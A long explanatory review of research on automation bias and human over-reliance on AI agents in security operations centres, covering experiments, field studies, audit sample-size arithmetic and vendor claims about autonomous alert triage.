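*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants long before AI agents existed. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then has to monitor the automatic system and, when it fails, take over or call someone more experienced, and automation makes both jobs harder.

Taking over from the machine requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After months of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. She also takes over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than the routine work the machine now does.

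Monitoring is hard because so little happens. Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people can't watch an uneventful display effectively for more than about half an hour. She saw a deeper difficulty when a company uses a computer because it makes better decisions than people do. The operator then can't check each decision as it happens, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

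In a SOC, an agent might handle hundreds of obvious phishing emails and leave the senior analyst to investigate the payroll laptop. By then she may not have searched a mailbox for hidden forwarding rules in months. She has one advantage over the plant operator, because she can usually search the records again before she acts, but she still has to know what to look for.

### Bad advice and missing advice

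*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of looking for other evidence. This bias leads people to follow wrong advice (errors of commission) and to miss problems because the machine did not flag them (errors of omission).

The analyst makes an error of commission if she agrees with an agent that wrongly labels the clerk's foreign login harmless, even though the result is a missed attack. She makes an error of omission if the agent never mentions the forwarding rule in the mailbox and she doesn't look for one. Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and that training and instructions did not prevent it.

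Wrong advice may do more harm than no advice. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues let people get used to a reliable decision aid in a simulated control task, then made it fail. Accuracy fell much further when the aid gave a wrong answer than when it gave no answer. This is a reason to let an agent return "undecided" instead of requiring a verdict on every alert.

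People can also trust a machine too little. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms often cause people to stop using automation that would help them. Target's decision to turn off automatic deletion may be an example.

### What SOC staff fear

Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 SOC staff from 17 organisations about these risks between January 2025 and April 2026. The interviewees were seven analysts, nine engineers, six managers or heads of security, and three people who attack their employers' systems to test them. Each sketched an ideal workflow that used a language model, argued against it, and then rated five risks: invented output, bias, declining performance over time, data leaks and over-reliance.

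Over-reliance got the highest rating in almost all the interviews, mainly because it could let a real attack through. Earlier studies of SOCs had found more concern about false alarms. M1, the head of security whose SOC triages impossible-traveller alerts with a language model, said of the change, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." Most interviewees wanted language models to assist analysts rather than make decisions alone.

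They named seven human factors that lead to over-reliance:

| Factor | How it leads to over-reliance |
|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | Analysts who know less about a subject trust suggestions more than senior colleagues do |
| Familiarisation | Constant use weakens the ability to check independently |
| Normalisation | As trust grows, people drift towards accepting answers uncritically |
| Time pressure | Busy analysts accept an answer as a shortcut |
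| Burnout and fatigue | Exhausted analysts have less energy for critical thinking |
| Presentation bias | A wrong answer can come with a coherent explanation |
| Identification | Analysts feel less responsible for a decision they share with a machine |

Several of these factors reinforce one another. A tired junior analyst with forty alerts left at the end of a night shift has little time or experience to question a well-written answer. More training might help with the lack of expertise, but it would do little to reduce the workload.

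M6, the SOC manager whose model had flagged the nightly backups, explained how normalisation might happen. People use a language model in their private lives and then at work. It works well in both, so one day they skip a review because that is easier. "And then they skip it again and again," M6 said, until the model makes more and more of the decisions without anyone noticing.

M6 was only predicting this, but a few interviewees admitted that they did not always verify a model's output. The prediction is plausible because analysts rarely see any harm from skipping a review. If one closure in a thousand is wrong, an analyst who skips 50 reviews has about a 5% chance of having missed a mistake. Even then, she will find out only if the attack comes to light in some other way, perhaps weeks later.

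E3, an engineer, argued that over-reliance would not matter if models never made errors. That is true, but Bainbridge's argument applies to any model that still makes some, because each improvement makes mistakes rarer and gives people less practice at spotting them.

Many interviewees wanted models to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. This makes sense when a missed attack does far more harm than a false alarm, but it would bring back the long queues of harmless alerts that SOCs bought the software to shorten.

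The interviews show what practitioners believe, not how often analysts accept wrong answers. Nineteen of the 25 interviewees worked in Europe, mostly in Western Europe, and all had volunteered for a study about language models. Thurner and colleagues put over-reliance on the list of risks they showed interviewees, which may have made it seem more important, though interviewees had raised their own concerns before seeing it.

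The preference for assistance may not be typical either. Tilbury and Flowerday (2025), in *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, surveyed 720 analysts, who preferred tasks to be handled entirely by people or entirely by machines and had little interest in sharing them. Approval and supervision both involve sharing tasks, so many analysts might dislike the jobs meant to keep the machine in check.

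### An experiment with 167 analysts

Experiments on over-reliance among security analysts are rare. Bono (2025) ran one for Microsoft, which sells the agent tested, and reported it in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*. Each of 167 outside analysts judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Of these analysts, 56 saw the agent's verdicts and could read its explanations, while a control group of 52 worked without AI. The other 59 did not know about the agent but saw the emails in its order, with the ones it considered malicious first.

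The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created some by reversing its verdict on a few of them and attaching a false explanation. Each analyst's queue had one email the agent wrongly labelled malicious and one it wrongly labelled harmless. The table shows how often the analysts themselves were wrong.

| Agent's verdict | Wrong answers from analysts who saw it | Wrong answers from analysts without AI |
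|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless, correctly | 14% | 35% |
| Malicious, wrongly | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, wrongly | 46% | 17% |

When the agent called a malicious email harmless, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack (about 26 of 56), compared with 17% of those without AI (about 9 of 52). The 29-point difference is too large to be explained by chance, but with so few people the true effect could be anywhere from about 12 to 46 points.

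Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's *malicious* verdicts, because the difference between the 54% and the 48% is not statistically significant. This is weak evidence, because the data are also consistent with an increase of as much as 24 points in the error rate from seeing a wrong verdict.

Bono had told the analysts that about 95% of the agent's "harmless" verdicts were correct, which was exactly the rate in their queues, so they were not simply overestimating it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests reducing automation bias by giving users accurate expectations. That was not enough in this experiment, although a group without the information might have done worse.

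Some of the agreement was also reasonable under the experiment's rules. Analysts earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one, so they maximised their expected points by calling an email malicious only if the chance that it was malicious exceeded 20%. The agent's harmless verdicts were wrong 5% of the time, so an analyst who believed that figure needed fairly strong evidence to disagree with one. Payment also depended on speed, which discouraged long investigations.

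A SOC might need a very different threshold. With the invented account-lock costs used earlier, a missed attack costs 49 times as much as a false alarm, so the threshold is 2%. At that threshold, a harmless verdict that is wrong 5% of the time should not reassure an analyst unless she finds evidence of her own. For every 20 harmless verdicts in the experiment, seeing the agent's answer prevented about four false alarms and caused 0.29 extra missed attacks. That is about one extra missed attack for every 14 false alarms prevented, which is a bad trade if a missed attack costs 49 times as much.

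Bono also argues from the same results that the agent should close emails on its own when it judges them harmless, since analysts tend to agree with those verdicts anyway and there is little benefit in showing them the emails. Microsoft's product already does this. But 54% of the analysts who saw a wrong harmless verdict still caught the mistake, and nobody would have caught it if the agent had closed the email by itself.

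The agent's error rate determines whether those catches justify the work. Analysts who saw the verdicts spent about 1.8 minutes on each harmless email. (The paper labels its times as seconds, but they match the reported totals only if they are minutes.) Reviewing closures takes a little over an hour for each attack caught if one closure in 20 is wrong, and about 56 hours if one in a thousand is. Bono's recommendation is therefore reasonable for a very accurate agent, but the SOC first has to know that its agent is that accurate.

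The experiment lasted only 25 emails, so it could not show whether people check less over months. It does show that a SOC can't assume a person has checked a closure just because she must approve it. Analysts must approve closures at the university SOC in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026).

### When disagreeing takes more work

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites a larger experiment from outside security. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and put mistakes in some of them. Half the participants only had to mark incorrect figures, while the others also had to correct them.

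The safety report is right that participants who had to supply a correction accepted more wrong figures. But they also rejected fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. A SOC should still worry that the extra effort made people more reluctant to object, because an attack that an analyst accepts as harmless can do more harm than dozens of unnecessary objections. If the SOC's software lets her confirm a closure with one click but requires a paragraph to reopen it, she has a reason to confirm. The SOC could require one sentence for either.

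Whether participants caught a mistake depended far more on the kind of mistake than on effort. They caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit, but only 31% of mistakes that required understanding the rules for counting emissions to recognise. An analyst may likewise notice that an agent has misread an address but miss that its conclusion makes no sense for her company's payroll system.

Participants with a favourable view of AI missed more mistakes, though this doesn't prove that their attitude was the cause. Neither a bonus for the most accurate 10% nor three wrong figures in a row at the start made a difference. Since every participant saw suggestions, Beck and colleagues could not measure how much better people would have done without them.

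### Do explanations help?

Many of the SOC staff in Thurner and colleagues' study wanted a model to give its reasoning and sources so they could check its answers. Others doubted that this would work. E5, an engineer, warned that a model "can provide a persuasive argument even when it is incorrect", and A4, an analyst, said that citations are not always reliable.

According to *Trusting the Tool*, a machine's explanations can make people rely on it too much, but they reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the task alone. Suppose an agent dismisses a clerk's foreign login because the clerk is travelling, and links to the hotel booking. The analyst can open the booking in ten seconds. If the agent instead writes that the login "fits the user's normal pattern", the analyst would have to search months of logs to check, and will probably accept the explanation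 without doing so.

The false explanations in Bono's experiment were of the less useful kind. For a malicious email that imitated Microsoft 365, he used the agent's explanation of a genuine Microsoft 365 email. Nothing in the explanation obviously contradicted the malicious email, and many analysts accepted it. Every verdict came with an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations made analysts more likely to accept wrong verdicts.

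Confidence scores have a similar weakness. An analyst may dismiss an alert with a 15% chance of being real because 15% sounds low, even if the SOC's costs justify investigating anything above 9%. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) proposes showing the score alongside a recommendation based on those costs. In the paper's simulation, this led to far fewer missed attacks than showing uncorrected scores.

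However, their simulated analysts just followed fixed rules. They escalated alerts scored above 70% when given uncorrected scores and above about 9% when given the recommendation, so they predictably missed fewer attacks with the recommendation. Chowdhury and Tanvir have designed a test with people but have not reported one. Their proposal is still sensible, because most analysts can't be expected to calculate a threshold during a shift.

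### Deciding before seeing the answer

*Trusting the Tool* reports that over-reliance falls when people have to decide before they see a machine's recommendation. They can't copy an answer they haven't seen, but they may dislike working this way. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and similar methods and found that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. A SOC that uses such a method for every alert should expect analysts to look for ways around it, such as entering "harmless" each time to reveal the machine's answer.

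Analysts in Bono's control group, who didn't see the agent's verdict, missed far fewer of the attacks that it had wrongly called harmless. But they also flagged 35% of the emails it had correctly called harmless, compared with 14% for analysts who saw the verdict, and they spent about 2.4 minutes on each harmless email instead of 1.8. If analysts decided first and then compared answers with the agent, they would have to look again at about a third of the harmless emails.

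The method would also take back most of the time automation saves, because the analyst has to investigate each alert from the beginning. It is better suited to rare, expensive actions. For example, an analyst asked to approve isolating a production server could read the evidence and write down her own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation.

### How many closures must somebody audit?

Under policy-setting, nobody reviews every case, so the SOC has to judge the agent from a sample. If it picks closures at random and investigates them again, finding no mistakes is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose the share of closures that are wrong is p. The chance that n random closures are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still give a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies:

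$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

For small p, the solution is roughly p = 3/n. After 100 clean audits, the SOC can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 3% of closures are wrong. To show a rate below 0.1%, it needs about 3,000 clean audits, and more if it finds mistakes:

| Wrong closures found | Audits needed to show a rate below 0.1% | Time at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 750 hours |
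| 1 | 4,700 | 1,200 hours |
| 2 | 6,300 | 1,600 hours |
| 3 | 7,800 | 1,900 hours |

A SOC that audits 20 closures a day would spend five hours a day on them and need 150 days to complete 3,000 audits. If the vendor changes the model in the fourth month, the earlier audits may no longer apply.

A small sample can make an agent look more reliable than it is. Microsoft's agent correctly identified all 11 malicious emails among the 93 that Bono collected for his experiment. With so few attacks, an agent that misses up to 24% of them could plausibly get the same result. Microsoft's own measurements on larger samples indicate that its agent misses about 20%.

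Even a proven wrong-closure rate of 0.1% can be useless if attacks are rare. In the earlier example of a SOC with 10 real attacks among 10,000 alerts, software that closed every alert would be wrong in only 0.1% of closures but would miss every attack. To show that its agent misses fewer than one attack in ten, this SOC would need to prove a wrong-closure rate below about 0.01%, which takes auditing about 30,000 closures without finding an error.

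The arithmetic also assumes that auditors catch every mistake. If they see the agent's verdict and catch only 54% of wrong closures, as the analysts in Bono's experiment did, 3,000 clean audits show a rate below about 0.19%, not 0.1%. If they don't see it and catch 83%, the figure is about 0.12%. Auditors should not see the verdict, although they will then raise more false alarms for the SOC to investigate.

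Another language model could do the audits much more cheaply. At AIDA's cost of 11 cents per alert, auditing 3,000 alerts would cost about $330. E6, an engineer in Thurner and colleagues' study, suggested a similar arrangement in which one agent is responsible for pointing out another's mistakes. But a clean result would rule out only the mistakes that the auditing model can recognise. Tsegai and colleagues found that all three of AIDA's agents accepted the same incomplete evidence for one attack.

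### Planting attacks

A SOC can measure missed attacks with far fewer cases by planting simulated attacks. If the agent catches 30 out of 30, the SOC can say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 10% of attacks like those. To show a rate below 1%, the agent would have to catch all of about 300. Airports test their staff in a similar way, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags.

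Planted attacks can also keep reviewers alert. In *Hacking the Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018), participants each processed 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. If a SOC's analysts review 200 closures a day and almost never find an attack, adding ten simulated attacks would raise the share of attacks to about 5% and give the analysts some of the practice that automation has taken away.

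The results apply only to the kinds of attack that somebody thought to plant. AIDA did well on website scans but missed most of the other attack alerts, of which there were few, so a SOC that planted only scans would have thought AIDA was excellent. Simulated attacks can also have giveaways, such as always coming from the same test account, and analysts or agents may learn to recognise those instead of the attack.

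An analyst who expects planted attacks may dismiss a real intrusion as a drill. The SOC manager can keep a private list of the planted attacks, require analysts to treat every attack as real, and step in before anyone disconnects a server because of a drill.

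## What have studies inside working centres found?

Few researchers have watched SOC staff use language models on real alerts. Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026), who analysed 892 posts from three Reddit cybersecurity forums, note that vendors increasingly market autonomous tools while researchers know little about how practitioners use them. Three studies took place inside SOCs, and a fourth tested analysts on real incidents.

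### An agent in a university's SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* is the most detailed of these studies. Over about 14 months of fieldwork, two doctoral students worked regular shifts as level 1 analysts in the SOC of a large university. Most of their colleagues were also students, who worked 10–20 hours a week.

The researchers noticed that analysts spent much of a shift copying values from one system into another and waiting. Suppose a campus computer triggers an alert by contacting a suspicious address. The analyst looks up the address in databases of known threats, searches the SIEM for the computer that contacted it, finds out which device was using that computer's network address at the time, and looks up the device's owner. Deciding what to do takes the analyst a small fraction of the time.

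They built an AI agent to do these searches and draft the report an analyst files when closing a ticket. The draft contains the evidence, a verdict and a recommended action. The agent could only read from the SOC's systems, so a mistake could waste an investigation but could not close a ticket, lock an account or isolate a computer. The agent ran on the SOC's own hardware, so no names or internal addresses left the university's network. It mostly used a small model called GLM-4.7-Flash.

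For the last four months, other analysts could choose to use the agent. The SOC's managers limited it to people they considered experienced, all of whom had worked there for at least six months. The researchers analysed 108 tickets from 29 April to 31 July 2026, excluding their own. Six analysts handled these tickets, but three of them handled 100 (42, 39 and 19), so the results mostly describe how those three worked.

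### What analysts kept and what they changed

Analysts reused the agent's text in 98 of the 108 reports they filed, or 91%. They copied it essentially word for word in 35 and used part of it in 63.

The researchers also scored how similar each draft was to the final report, and the median was 96.7%. Even reports that analysts wrote from scratch typically scored about 51%, because two reports on the same incident will mention the same addresses and computers, so the score makes drafts look more useful than they were. Still, 59 final reports scored at least 95%, so analysts often filed a draft with hardly any changes.

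They were less willing to accept the agent's judgement. The table compares the agent's verdicts with theirs. Some of the counts are calculated from the paper's totals.

| Agent's verdict | Tickets | Analyst agreed | Analyst chose a less serious verdict | Analyst chose a more serious verdict | Analyst deleted the recommended action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 12 | 26 | 2 | 24 |
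| Malicious | 30 | 22 | 8 | 0 | 10 |

The analysts changed 36 verdicts, making 34 of them less serious. Fifteen of these 34 came from one type of alert, about a service that lets people on the internet reach a program on a private computer. The agent marked these alerts as uncertain, but the analysts closed the tickets as harmless because they knew that students at the university often use the service. These were probably benign triggers that the agent lacked the local knowledge to recognise. However, attackers use the same service, and the researchers do not report that anyone later confirmed that all 15 were harmless.

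In seven cases, the agent's verdict was "malicious" and the analyst's was "harmless". The researchers consider one of these a clear mistake by the agent. A computer had contacted a website that shows visitors their own internet address, which some malware also does. The alert included a link to a sample of such malware as background information, and the agent reported the sample as if it had been found on the computer. The other six were judgement calls. In four of them, the firewall had already blocked the traffic, so the analysts saw no need to act.

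Analysts deleted the recommended action from 34 of the 70 drafts with an uncertain or malicious verdict. At least two were unnecessary because someone had already taken them. An agent able to carry out its own recommendations would often have done something the analysts didn't want. Some of these actions would have done little harm, because the recommendations included further investigation as well as blocking and isolating.

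### Did analysts accept wrong answers?

The researchers suggest that their observations ease the concern about analysts trusting AI too much, because analysts read the drafts, changed verdicts and caught mistakes. In one case, the agent named a suspicious web address that it had made up. The address appeared neither in the alert nor in any of the agent's search results, and the analyst discovered the mistake by asking where it came from.

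But the study did not measure how many errors analysts accepted. That would require someone to investigate the tickets again without seeing the agent's work. The researchers acknowledge that the analysts were not independent judges of accuracy, and suggest hiring other analysts to redo some tickets. They also looked for claims that the agent's searches did not support, and found only the invented address. This check cannot reveal searches that the agent should have made but didn't.

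The changed verdicts are also weak evidence against over-reliance, because in nearly all of them the agent had overstated the threat. Missed attacks come from wrong "harmless" verdicts, and analysts accepted all 38 "harmless" verdicts the agent gave. All 38 may have been correct, but analysts in Bono's experiment often accepted wrong "harmless" verdicts, so acceptance is little evidence that a verdict is correct. Even if an independent expert had confirmed all 38, the SOC could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 8% of such verdicts are wrong.

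The other evidence is mixed. Analysts sent the agent a follow-up message on only 17 of the 108 tickets, but they added their own screenshots to 51 reports, so they were often looking at the evidence themselves. Towards the end, the analyst with the most tickets told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion," meaning the agent. The SOC had not officially approved the agent, and analysts used it at their own risk. The researchers recognise that this may have made the analysts more careful than they would be with an approved product.

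### Why screenshots mattered

Analysts hardly used the agent at first. Its early drafts reported the results of each search as text. The text was correct, but the analysts would not rely on it, and one insisted on repeating every search by hand.

The analysts' reports always included screenshots of the pages they had consulted, so the researchers changed the agent's tools to provide them too. Whenever the agent looked something up, ordinary software opened the page and took a screenshot. The agent's language model could invent text about a search result but could not produce images, so an analyst could see at a glance that the result was genuine.

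Analysts used the agent for 108 tickets, 105 of them after it began attaching screenshots on 28 May. They kept at least some of its screenshots in 90% of the later reports. The agent handled 1.4% of the SOC's tickets in the first four weeks and 47.9% in the last four.

The timing suggests the screenshots helped, but there was no comparison group. Meanwhile, analysts were getting used to the agent, and the researchers kept improving it. Still, the effect fits earlier findings on explanations that are easy to check.

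However, a screenshot shows only that the agent made a particular search, which may have been in the wrong place. On at least one ticket, the analyst told the agent that its screenshot was empty because the agent had searched only one kind of log. A less attentive analyst might have filed the screenshot as evidence that nothing was wrong, a mistake that Tsegai and colleagues' agents often made by themselves.

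### Analysts rewrite the instructions

The agent followed written instructions that set out what order to search in, when to give up on a line of inquiry and how to arrange the report. Analysts could edit these instructions without a programmer's help and save several versions. The researchers wrote a new default version in July, after analysts described what they wanted to read.

| Instructions | Tickets | Median similarity between draft and final report |
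|---|---|---|
| Original default | 38 | 69.8% |
| Researchers' revised default | 15 | 94.2% |
| Written by an analyst | 55 | 98.2% |

The researchers conclude that analysts became more comfortable trusting the agent as they shaped its behaviour. A simpler explanation is that analysts have less to change when a draft already has the headings and level of detail they like, whether or not its conclusion is right. Results with the revised default suggest this, because it changed only the report's layout, not the investigation, yet similarity was almost as high as with the analysts' own instructions. The analysts who liked the agent most may also have been the ones who wrote instructions.

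Letting analysts adapt the agent is still useful, because they have information about the organisation that the agent lacks. But their instructions can create gaps that an attacker could use. During one investigation, an analyst told the agent that everything ending in the university's web domain was "not malicious". That is usually true, but not when an attacker has taken over one of the university's servers. The analyst wrote this in a message about a single ticket, but in saved instructions it would affect every later ticket, like an overly broad exception for nightly backups. A second person should therefore review saved instructions, as with playbooks.

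### How much time did the agent save?

The researchers estimate that the agent saved its three heaviest users 30–50% of the time they spent on a ticket. They measured how long each ticket took with the agent but had no records of how long tickets took without it, so they relied on interviews with analysts before and after the analysts started using the agent.

| Analyst | Median time with the agent | Analyst's earlier estimate without it | Saving the analyst later reported |
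|---|---|---|---|
| 42 tickets | 9.9 minutes | 10–20 minutes | About half |
| 39 tickets | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, or up to an hour if unfamiliar | About 40% |
| 19 tickets | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes if routine, 20–30 if complex | 10 minutes per ticket |

The figures for the analyst with 39 tickets fit together well. For the one with 42, the saving could be from almost nothing to half, depending on which end of the estimate is right. The analyst with 19 tickets can't have saved 10 minutes on a routine ticket that used to take 8. This analyst's median time with the agent was more than twice the estimate for a routine ticket, so the reported saving makes sense only if most of these tickets were complex, and the researchers don't report whether they were.

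The measured times probably make the agent look slower than it was, because the clock kept running when an analyst took a break or dealt with another alert. Analysts also decided which tickets to give the agent, and they may have picked those it handled well, which could make it look faster. A fairer test would assign tickets at random and time the work with and without the agent. The researchers considered controlled experiments infeasible because they wanted to disrupt the SOC as little as possible.

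If the analysts judged their time savings correctly, the agent saved the three of them about 13 hours in three months. That is little time saved by an agent that took two researchers many months to design, even though they were also doing other work. But analysts used it much more by the end, and a busier SOC would save more. The main uncertainty is whether another SOC could use the agent without repeating the fieldwork, because the researchers built it around one university's systems and habits. They leave this question for future research.

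### A second SOC, studied by some of the same people

*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a project so similar that a reader might think it took place in the same SOC. The two papers share two authors, Daniel Lende and Xinming Ou, and some funding. In both projects, two doctoral students joined a SOC and built tools with its analysts.

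But this SOC belonged to a multinational company and its staff worked remotely. The research took place between July and November 2025 and involved 18 people, including the SOC's director and the company's head of information security. The papers therefore describe two SOCs, but they are not fully independent evidence because overlapping teams used the same method and may have had the same hopes for it.

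Hahn and colleagues built three tools with small language models that ran within the company's own infrastructure. One wrote searches for the SIEM, another drafted reports on the root causes of incidents, and the third was meant to find computers that had stopped reporting to the company's security software.

The search tool worked poorly at first. The researchers had given it examples from the SIEM vendor's website, which did not reflect the company's own logs. It also couldn't read the alert an analyst was working on, so it filled in generic or invented values. The researchers added a box for pasting in logs and asked analysts for examples of searches they had used. The analysts were too busy to provide many until the SOC's director told them to. After these changes, analysts used the tool more and complained less. Like the university's agent, it became useful once it had local information,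 and collecting that information took analysts' time.

To work by itself, the third tool needed to fetch records from the company's internal systems, such as which computers were reporting, but the company's AI governance team had not approved this. The researchers explained how they would control the model's access but did not get approval during the project, so analysts continued to give the tool the data manually. The company was still far from authorising a model to isolate servers.

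Analysts said the tools saved time. One recent recruit regularly started investigations with the root-cause tool, while another analyst used the tools only occasionally. Hahn and colleagues did not measure time or accuracy, so the evidence is mainly what people told researchers who had built the tools and attended their meetings. People may have been reluctant to criticise the tools to those researchers.

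### What analysts ask a chatbot

In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) studied a simpler arrangement at eSentire, which monitors other organisations' systems. Its analysts could question GPT-4, an OpenAI model, through a web page. The model had no access to the company's systems and could not search the internet. Between May 2023 and March 2024, 45 analysts sent it 3,090 queries that it could answer.

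The largest group of queries, 31%, was about understanding or writing commands. Attackers often run long, obscure commands on a computer they have broken into, and an analyst could paste one into the chat and ask what it does. Another 22% of queries were requests to write or improve text, such as a description of an incident, and 11% were for help with program code and search patterns.

Only about 4% asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Singh and colleagues interpret this as a preference for evidence over recommendations, with analysts keeping the decision for themselves. The preference may be real, and Thurner and colleagues' interviewees mostly wanted assistance too. But analysts would also have had little reason to ask the model whether an alert was a real attack, because it couldn't search the logs and company policy prohibited them from giving it confidential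 information.

An explanation can also influence a decision without containing a formal verdict. GPT-4's explanations of commands often pointed out suspicious behaviour. One described a command as an attempt to log in as a certain user without a password. An analyst who reads that has practically received a verdict, although Singh and colleagues count her question as a request for an explanation. They systematically classified the questions but not the answers, and they didn't record what analysts decided afterwards, so their data can't show how much the model influenced those decisions.

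Use of the model grew from fewer than 10 queries a day in the first months to more than 30 in early 2024. It varied widely among analysts, with one sending around 600 queries and 34 of the 45 falling into the lowest-use group. Thirteen analysts used the model for only a month or two. Most of these showed no sign of frustration, but one stopped after two wrong answers in a row and another after the model refused a request. The people who keep using a voluntary tool are therefore partly those who have not seen it fail.

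Ndichu and colleagues gave this study their top grade for realism because the analysts were working on live investigations. It does not show that the model helped, because Singh and colleagues measured neither speed nor accuracy. They also warn that some analysts may have used the model because it was new. eSentire helped fund the research. GPT-4 is now an old model, and current AI agents can run the searches that these analysts had to run themselves, so analysts may use them quite differently.

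### Who should write the incident summary?

The remaining study is an experiment, not an observation of daily work. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) tested language models on summarising 50 real security incidents, with 18 analysts taking part. According to the university researchers' account of the experiment, summaries a model wrote alone often left out critical details or contained factual errors. When analysts worked with the model, summaries could take less effort to write and be clearer and more consistent.

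This matters for policy-setting because people who review incidents afterwards depend on a record of what happened. Suppose an agent locks the clerk's account, but its summary leaves out the forwarding rule in her mailbox. The SOC manager who reads the summary on Friday will think the case is closed, while the attacker keeps receiving the clerk's emails about payments. The manager could avoid this by checking the original logs for a sample of incidents. Having an analyst correct every summary would also help, but it would bring back some of the work the SOC wanted to automate.

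### No study observed a policy-only SOC

None of these four studies examined a centre where people only set policy and reviewed the results. The university's centre came closest, because its agent could investigate without human help, but the agent took no action and an analyst closed every ticket. Vendors report more autonomy in their own SOCs, and those figures need separate scrutiny.

| Study | Setting | What the machine could do | What the researchers measured | Main weakness |
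|---|---|---|---|---|
| *It is Not Yet Another Tool* | University SOC, with 108 tickets from six analysts | Search internal systems, draft reports and recommend actions | Reuse of drafts, agreement with verdicts, and time per ticket | Nobody independently checked the answers, and times without the agent were estimates |
| Hahn and colleagues | A multinational company's remote SOC, with 18 participants | Draft searches and incident reports, and process data that analysts supplied | Analysts' opinions and the researchers' observations | No measurements of time or accuracy |
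| Singh and colleagues | A hired SOC, with 3,090 queries from 45 analysts | Answer questions, with no access to internal systems | What analysts asked and how often | No record of whether the answers were right or how they affected decisions |
| Kramer and colleagues | Experiment with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents | Write summaries, alone or with an analyst | Quality of the summaries and analysts' effort | It tested one writing task outside daily SOC work |

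## What do companies report about their own autonomous operations?

Sophos, a security company that monitors systems for 40,000 customers, reports more autonomy than researchers found in any of those studies. It says AI closed 52% of the cases in this service over twelve months without human intervention, within limits that analysts set (Sophos, 2026). Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Google also publish figures on machines that triage alerts or contain attacks. All four companies sell the products they are measuring and choose which results to publish.

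### What each company lets a machine do

Microsoft's security software, Defender, has a feature called automatic attack disruption. According to Microsoft's documentation, Defender combines signals from computers, accounts and email into one incident, works out which computers and accounts the attacker controls, and acts without asking anyone. It can isolate a computer, disable an account, or stop other computers from communicating with a suspicious device. Staff can undo any of these actions and exempt particular accounts and devices, although Microsoft advises against exemptions.

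Microsoft adds in a post that automatic isolation works only on workstations so far and has a time limit. Customers can choose which services an isolated computer may keep using. At the clerk's company, the third laptop could have stayed connected to the payroll service while Defender cut off everything else, if somebody had set this up beforehand.

CrowdStrike's *Falcon Complete* describes a monitoring service in which AI agents classify alerts, while playbooks approved by experts isolate computers and stop malicious programs. Google Cloud sells a finished agent that investigates alerts and gives a verdict, but offers its agents for containing attacks only as a preview.

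According to the trade publication MSSP Alert, Sophos lets AI handle common, well-defined activity while people watch, and sends cases that need judgement or knowledge of the business to an analyst. Sophos calls the first arrangement "human-on-the-loop", but responses take 89 seconds, so it is closer to one where people set policy and machines handle incidents.

| Company | What the machine may do alone | What stays with people | Figure claimed | What the figure counts | Who judged correctness |
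|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Isolate workstations, disable accounts, block devices | Investigating, repairing and reconnecting | At least 99% precision | Detections by the automatic system | Microsoft's models and experts |
| CrowdStrike | Classify alerts and run approved playbooks | Complex, high-stakes decisions | Over 98% "accuracy" | AI triage decisions compared with analysts' | CrowdStrike's own analysts |
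| Sophos | Respond to and close cases within set limits | Cases that need judgement | 52% closed by AI | Cases in its monitoring service | Nobody, because the figure counts closures whether right or wrong |
| Google | Investigate alerts and give verdicts | "Critical, high-impact actions", as TechInformed quotes Google | Over 5 million alerts investigated | Investigations, with no total to compare them with | Nobody, because the figure counts investigations whether right or wrong |

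The software that contains attacks without approval at Microsoft and CrowdStrike is mostly narrow automation. Microsoft's Defender picks from a fixed list of responses, and CrowdStrike's playbooks do the same thing every time. The companies' results are therefore better evidence for this kind of automation than for AI agents that devise their own responses.

CrowdStrike is moving towards more autonomy. It announced that customers can set each workflow anywhere from human approval to "fully autonomous execution" (CrowdStrike, 2026). But the announcement covers some unreleased features and does not show how many customers choose full autonomy.

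### What does 98% agreement mean?

CrowdStrike's 98% figure is the share of the agent's triage decisions that match those of the company's own analysts. CrowdStrike (2025) called it an "agreement rate" when it introduced the agent. In its newer data sheet, the company calls it "accuracy" and explains the comparison in a footnote.

Agreement with an analyst is a weak measure of a program's performance when few alerts are real attacks. Suppose a SOC gets 10,000 alerts, of which 100 (1%) are real attacks, and an analyst judges all of them correctly. The table compares three imaginary programs with that analyst.

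| Program | Attacks caught | Harmless alerts wrongly flagged | Agreement with the analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls everything harmless | 0 of 100 | 0 of 9,900 | 99% |
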